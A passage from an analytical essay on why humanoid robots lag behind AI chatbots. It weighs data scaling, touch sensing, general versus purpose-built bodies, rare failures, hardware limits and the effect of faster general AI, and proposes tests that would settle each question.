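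Dyna's results are the best guide to how much robots improve with more human video. On 14 tasks, with some robot training at the end, its average score was 20% after 1,000 hours of human video, 28% after 10,000, 45% after 100,000 and 53% after a million, an average gain of about 11 points per tenfold increase. Goldberg's 100,000 years is about 877 million hours, nearly three more tenfold increases, which would bring the score to roughly 85% if the trend held. This is a crude extrapolation, and practice on the job itself could add a good deal. But a robot that scored 85% would still need a lot of help, so closing the gap in hours probably wouldn't be enough by itself.

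Money is less of an obstacle than it may seem. An industry expert cited in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) says an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to film and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare for training. At those prices, 100,000 years of footage would cost about $90 billion. That is a huge sum for a robotics company, but the missing data now has a price, whereas in 2025 nobody could have bought it for any amount.

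If the curves flattened while robots still fumbled ordinary objects, that would count against the view that data is the limiting factor, but the curves haven't flattened so far. Goldberg's long timetable would be wrong if dependable general-purpose robots arrived with only a few thousand years of recordings.

### Touch

Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum and several factory robots, thinks the industry is collecting the wrong data. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (Brooks, 2025) argues that machine learning's successes in speech, images and language relied on careful preparation of the input. For speech recognition, engineers first split the sound into frequency bands, using methods from the telephone industry, which had spent decades finding out what listeners need to hear. There is no such tradition for touch, because nobody has worked out how to record it,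 store it and play it back.

Brooks argues that people need touch to be dexterous. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 in each fingertip. In an experiment by the neuroscientist Roland Johansson, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she dropped and fumbled matches and took four times as long. Brooks concludes that robots can't learn dexterity from video alone, and that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

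The match experiment is weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that dexterity depends on touch, because the woman did light the match. She could also still feel the rest of her hand, so the test doesn't show what a person with no sense of touch can do. A reader gave Brooks a stronger counterexample, a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from a factory worker's. A person can reach into a bag without looking, recognise the keys by feel and pull them out, and vision can't replace that ability.

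Robots have since done some of the things that sceptics thought were far off. In September 2025, in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots*, Goldberg named picking up a wine glass and changing a light bulb as things no robot could do. *Motus2* (2026), published the following August, reports a robot screwing in a bulb in 18 of 20 attempts. The researchers fine-tuned the same model on the same robot data from three different starting points:

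| Task | No human video | Human video first | Human video, then general robot data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a ball | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Multi-finger task | 0% | 35% | 70% |
| Attaching an eraser | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| Screwing in a bulb | 0% | 55% | 90% |
| Putting down a phone | 0% | 15% | 60% |
| Average | 0% | 51% | 84% |

The gap between the first two columns comes from video with no record of touch, which is some evidence against Brooks's view. Dyna's robots gave a similar result for turning a key in a lockbox. They never succeeded when trained on up to 100,000 hours of human video, but succeeded 90% of the time with a million hours. Someone who tested them only at 100,000 hours could reasonably have concluded that their hands were the limiting factor.

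Neither result settles the matter, because the robot could see both the bulb and the key. The bulb test also had 20 attempts, so the true success rate could be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Brooks's bag is a better test because the robot would have to find the keys by feel. Researchers could also compare one robot's performance on the same task with its touch sensors on and off. Brooks would be wrong if a robot that learned only from ordinary video could find the keys. Success by a robot with good fingertip sensors wouldn't refute his essay, since he claims only that cameras aren't enough.

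In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), Brooks still predicts that dexterous hands will be generally available in 2030 at the earliest. He also states that nobody had shown a robot getting around ordinary homes, with their steps, clutter and narrow gaps. Figure's test in 30 rented homes soon afterwards partly answers this, though the homes may have been tidier than most.

### One body or many machines

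Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, describes a choice between millions of kinds of robot that each do one job and one humanoid that does millions of jobs. A single design could reuse its engineering and training data across all those jobs. Understanding AI points out that conventional machines already do most of the individual tasks that justify a heavy investment. The remaining work is largely jobs too small or too varied to warrant a dedicated machine.

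The opposing argument is that a machine built for a job usually does it better. Schunk, a German company, sells more than 1,000 kinds of two-fingered gripper, which suggests that even the simplest robot hand works better when it is the right size for the job. Dulianinov (2026), in *Humanoid robots won't be the future*, expects purpose-built robots to win in factories. Brooks expects many specialised forms, some with wheels, three arms or suction cups, which people will still call humanoids. Brooks's current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he, like Adcock, has a commercial interest in the debate.

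According to the Deccan Herald, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, could do five times as much work in a year as a person because it can work around the clock. A full-time worker does about 2,000 hours a year, and a year has 8,760. To do five times as much, even a robot that never stopped would have to work about 14% faster than a person. If it took the same charging breaks as Digit 5, it would have to work about 25% faster.

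Adapting a robot to new items also takes time. In a pharmaceutical warehouse in China, a Galbot robot needed five minutes of training for each new item. At that rate, training it for a warehouse with 5,000 products would take more than 400 hours.

Much of this dispute is about legs, since a robot on wheels can be general-purpose too. Brooks points out that a robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs eight times as much, so feeling safe beside a half-size humanoid is poor evidence that a full-size one is safe.

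The case for a single adaptable robot would be much stronger if a customer kept one busy moving totes in the morning and packing boxes in the afternoon. If customers are still buying one robot per job several years from now, as they mostly are today, that would favour purpose-built machines.

### Rare failures

Another view is that robots can already do plenty of useful tasks and the remaining work is to eliminate failures. Self-driving cars are the usual comparison. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, said he was committed to ensuring that his 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence. The cars could already drive themselves most of the time. After years of work on unusual situations, Waymo operates in 11 cities a decade later. The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins, quoted by Understanding AI, wrote that robot manipulation now feels like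 self-driving did in 2015.

The comparison with self-driving cars may be too pessimistic. One bad mistake by a car can kill someone, while Ambi's sorting machines drop a package a few times an hour and customers still use them. The machines also need human help far more often than would be acceptable for a car. Developers can start with jobs like this, where failures cost little.

It may also be too generous to today's robots, which cannot do some tasks at all. In January 2026 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a second set of challenges, which included hammering a nail, making a bed and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, Understanding AI could find no announced solution to any of them.

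A log of a robot's failures would help show whether poor reliability is the main limit in a given job. If the robot fails in hundreds of different ways, each of them rare, the reliability view is right about that job. If half its failures involve the same soft bag, it lacks a skill, and more data or a better gripper would help more than gradually fixing rare failures. If low-cost robots almost never failed but still found no buyers, that would be evidence against the reliability view as a whole.

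### How far the answers compete

Pete Florence, Generalist's chief executive, gives an example of what is still hard. A robot has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip, and somebody hands it a backpack with buckles. Suppose this happens once in 50 bags and the robot fails each time. The developer, Brooks and the customer would each see a different problem in the same failure. The developer would see missing data, because no recording contained a buckle. Brooks would notice that the robot can't feel whether the buckle has clicked. The customer would see a 98% success rate and the need to employ someone to help the robot.

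Reliability and cost are therefore measures of how well a robot works, while data, touch and the body are possible causes. They compete only as advice on what to fix first, and a few comparisons can separate them:

| Comparison | What the difference reflects |
|---|---|
| A person working by hand and the same person steering the robot | The robot's body and the operator's lack of touch |
| A person steering the robot and the robot's own policy | What the policy has failed to learn |
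| The policy in a familiar place and in a new one | Lack of variety in the training data |
| The robot's first week and its fiftieth | Wear, and failures too rare to show up in tests |

The most useful comparison available is between a robot's policy and a person steering the same robot. In Arkhangelskiy's tests, a person steering the arm was about seven times faster than the best policy, using the same gripper with almost no touch feedback. Hardware was therefore not the main limit, at least for moving spoons and towels between bins. Tau's remotely steered housekeeper suggests the same for cleaning. Steering provides little evidence about tasks that people can't do through a robot at all, and Brooks would expect most factory work to be among them.

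The third comparison gives mixed results. Robotera's robots worked at one-sixth of their laboratory speed once they left the laboratory, but Figure's policy for a familiar place did no better than Helix 2.5 in unfamiliar homes. There is hardly any public evidence for the fourth comparison, because so few robots have worked for fifty weeks.

Some failures come from hardware, and more training data would not prevent them. According to Understanding AI, several of Agility's robots began to collapse whenever they crouched, then worked normally once they stood up again. A circuit board in the leg had been flexing, and after thousands of steps, crouching had begun to pull a cable loose. Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, can work for 5 to 15 minutes before it needs about 10 minutes to cool, so even with a perfect control policy it could work only 33% to 60% of the time.

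### Whether faster AI removes the limit

General AI models are improving so quickly that all these arguments could soon be out of date. In March 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the gap between humanoids and useful work a "few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American. In September 2026 OpenAI's Astra briefly ranked first on a robot-control benchmark, ahead of models built specifically for that task. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model might well handle both reasoning and movement. Williams also expects roboticists to use such models to build simulations and generate training data, which could help even if the models never control robots directly.

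Brooks concedes in his own essay that language models became fluent without any experience of the physical world, which nearly everyone in the field had thought necessary. This is the best precedent for robots becoming dexterous without a kind of data thought to be essential. A reader asked why dexterity should be different. One answer is that language models could learn much of what they needed from existing text, but people haven't written down details such as how hard to hold an egg.

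Artificial Analysis's test, in which language models could manage sums and chess moves but not the laundry, gives some reason to doubt that general AI progress carries over to physical work. A model that learned to load the washing machine within a year, with no special training, would be strong evidence that it does. If scores on chess and sums kept rising but models still could not do the laundry, the limiting factor would be something other than general model ability.

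Physical trials also take time that better software can't remove. Suppose a company takes a year to get a robot ready for a new job, and spends four months of that running it, waiting for parts to fail and fixing them. If AI did everything else instantly, the process would be only three times as fast. More robots would shorten the testing, but a fault that appears only after one leg has taken thousands of steps will still take that many steps to find.

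The price of hardware may be the slowest factor to improve. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks as saying that today's machines are perhaps four times as large as they need to be for the loads that people lift, which might allow a fourfold cut in price. Computing has fallen in price by far larger factors. Agility's forecast for Digit 5 depends on a fivefold cut in the cost of materials, which in turn depends on demand for 10,000 robots a year while the robots are still expensive.
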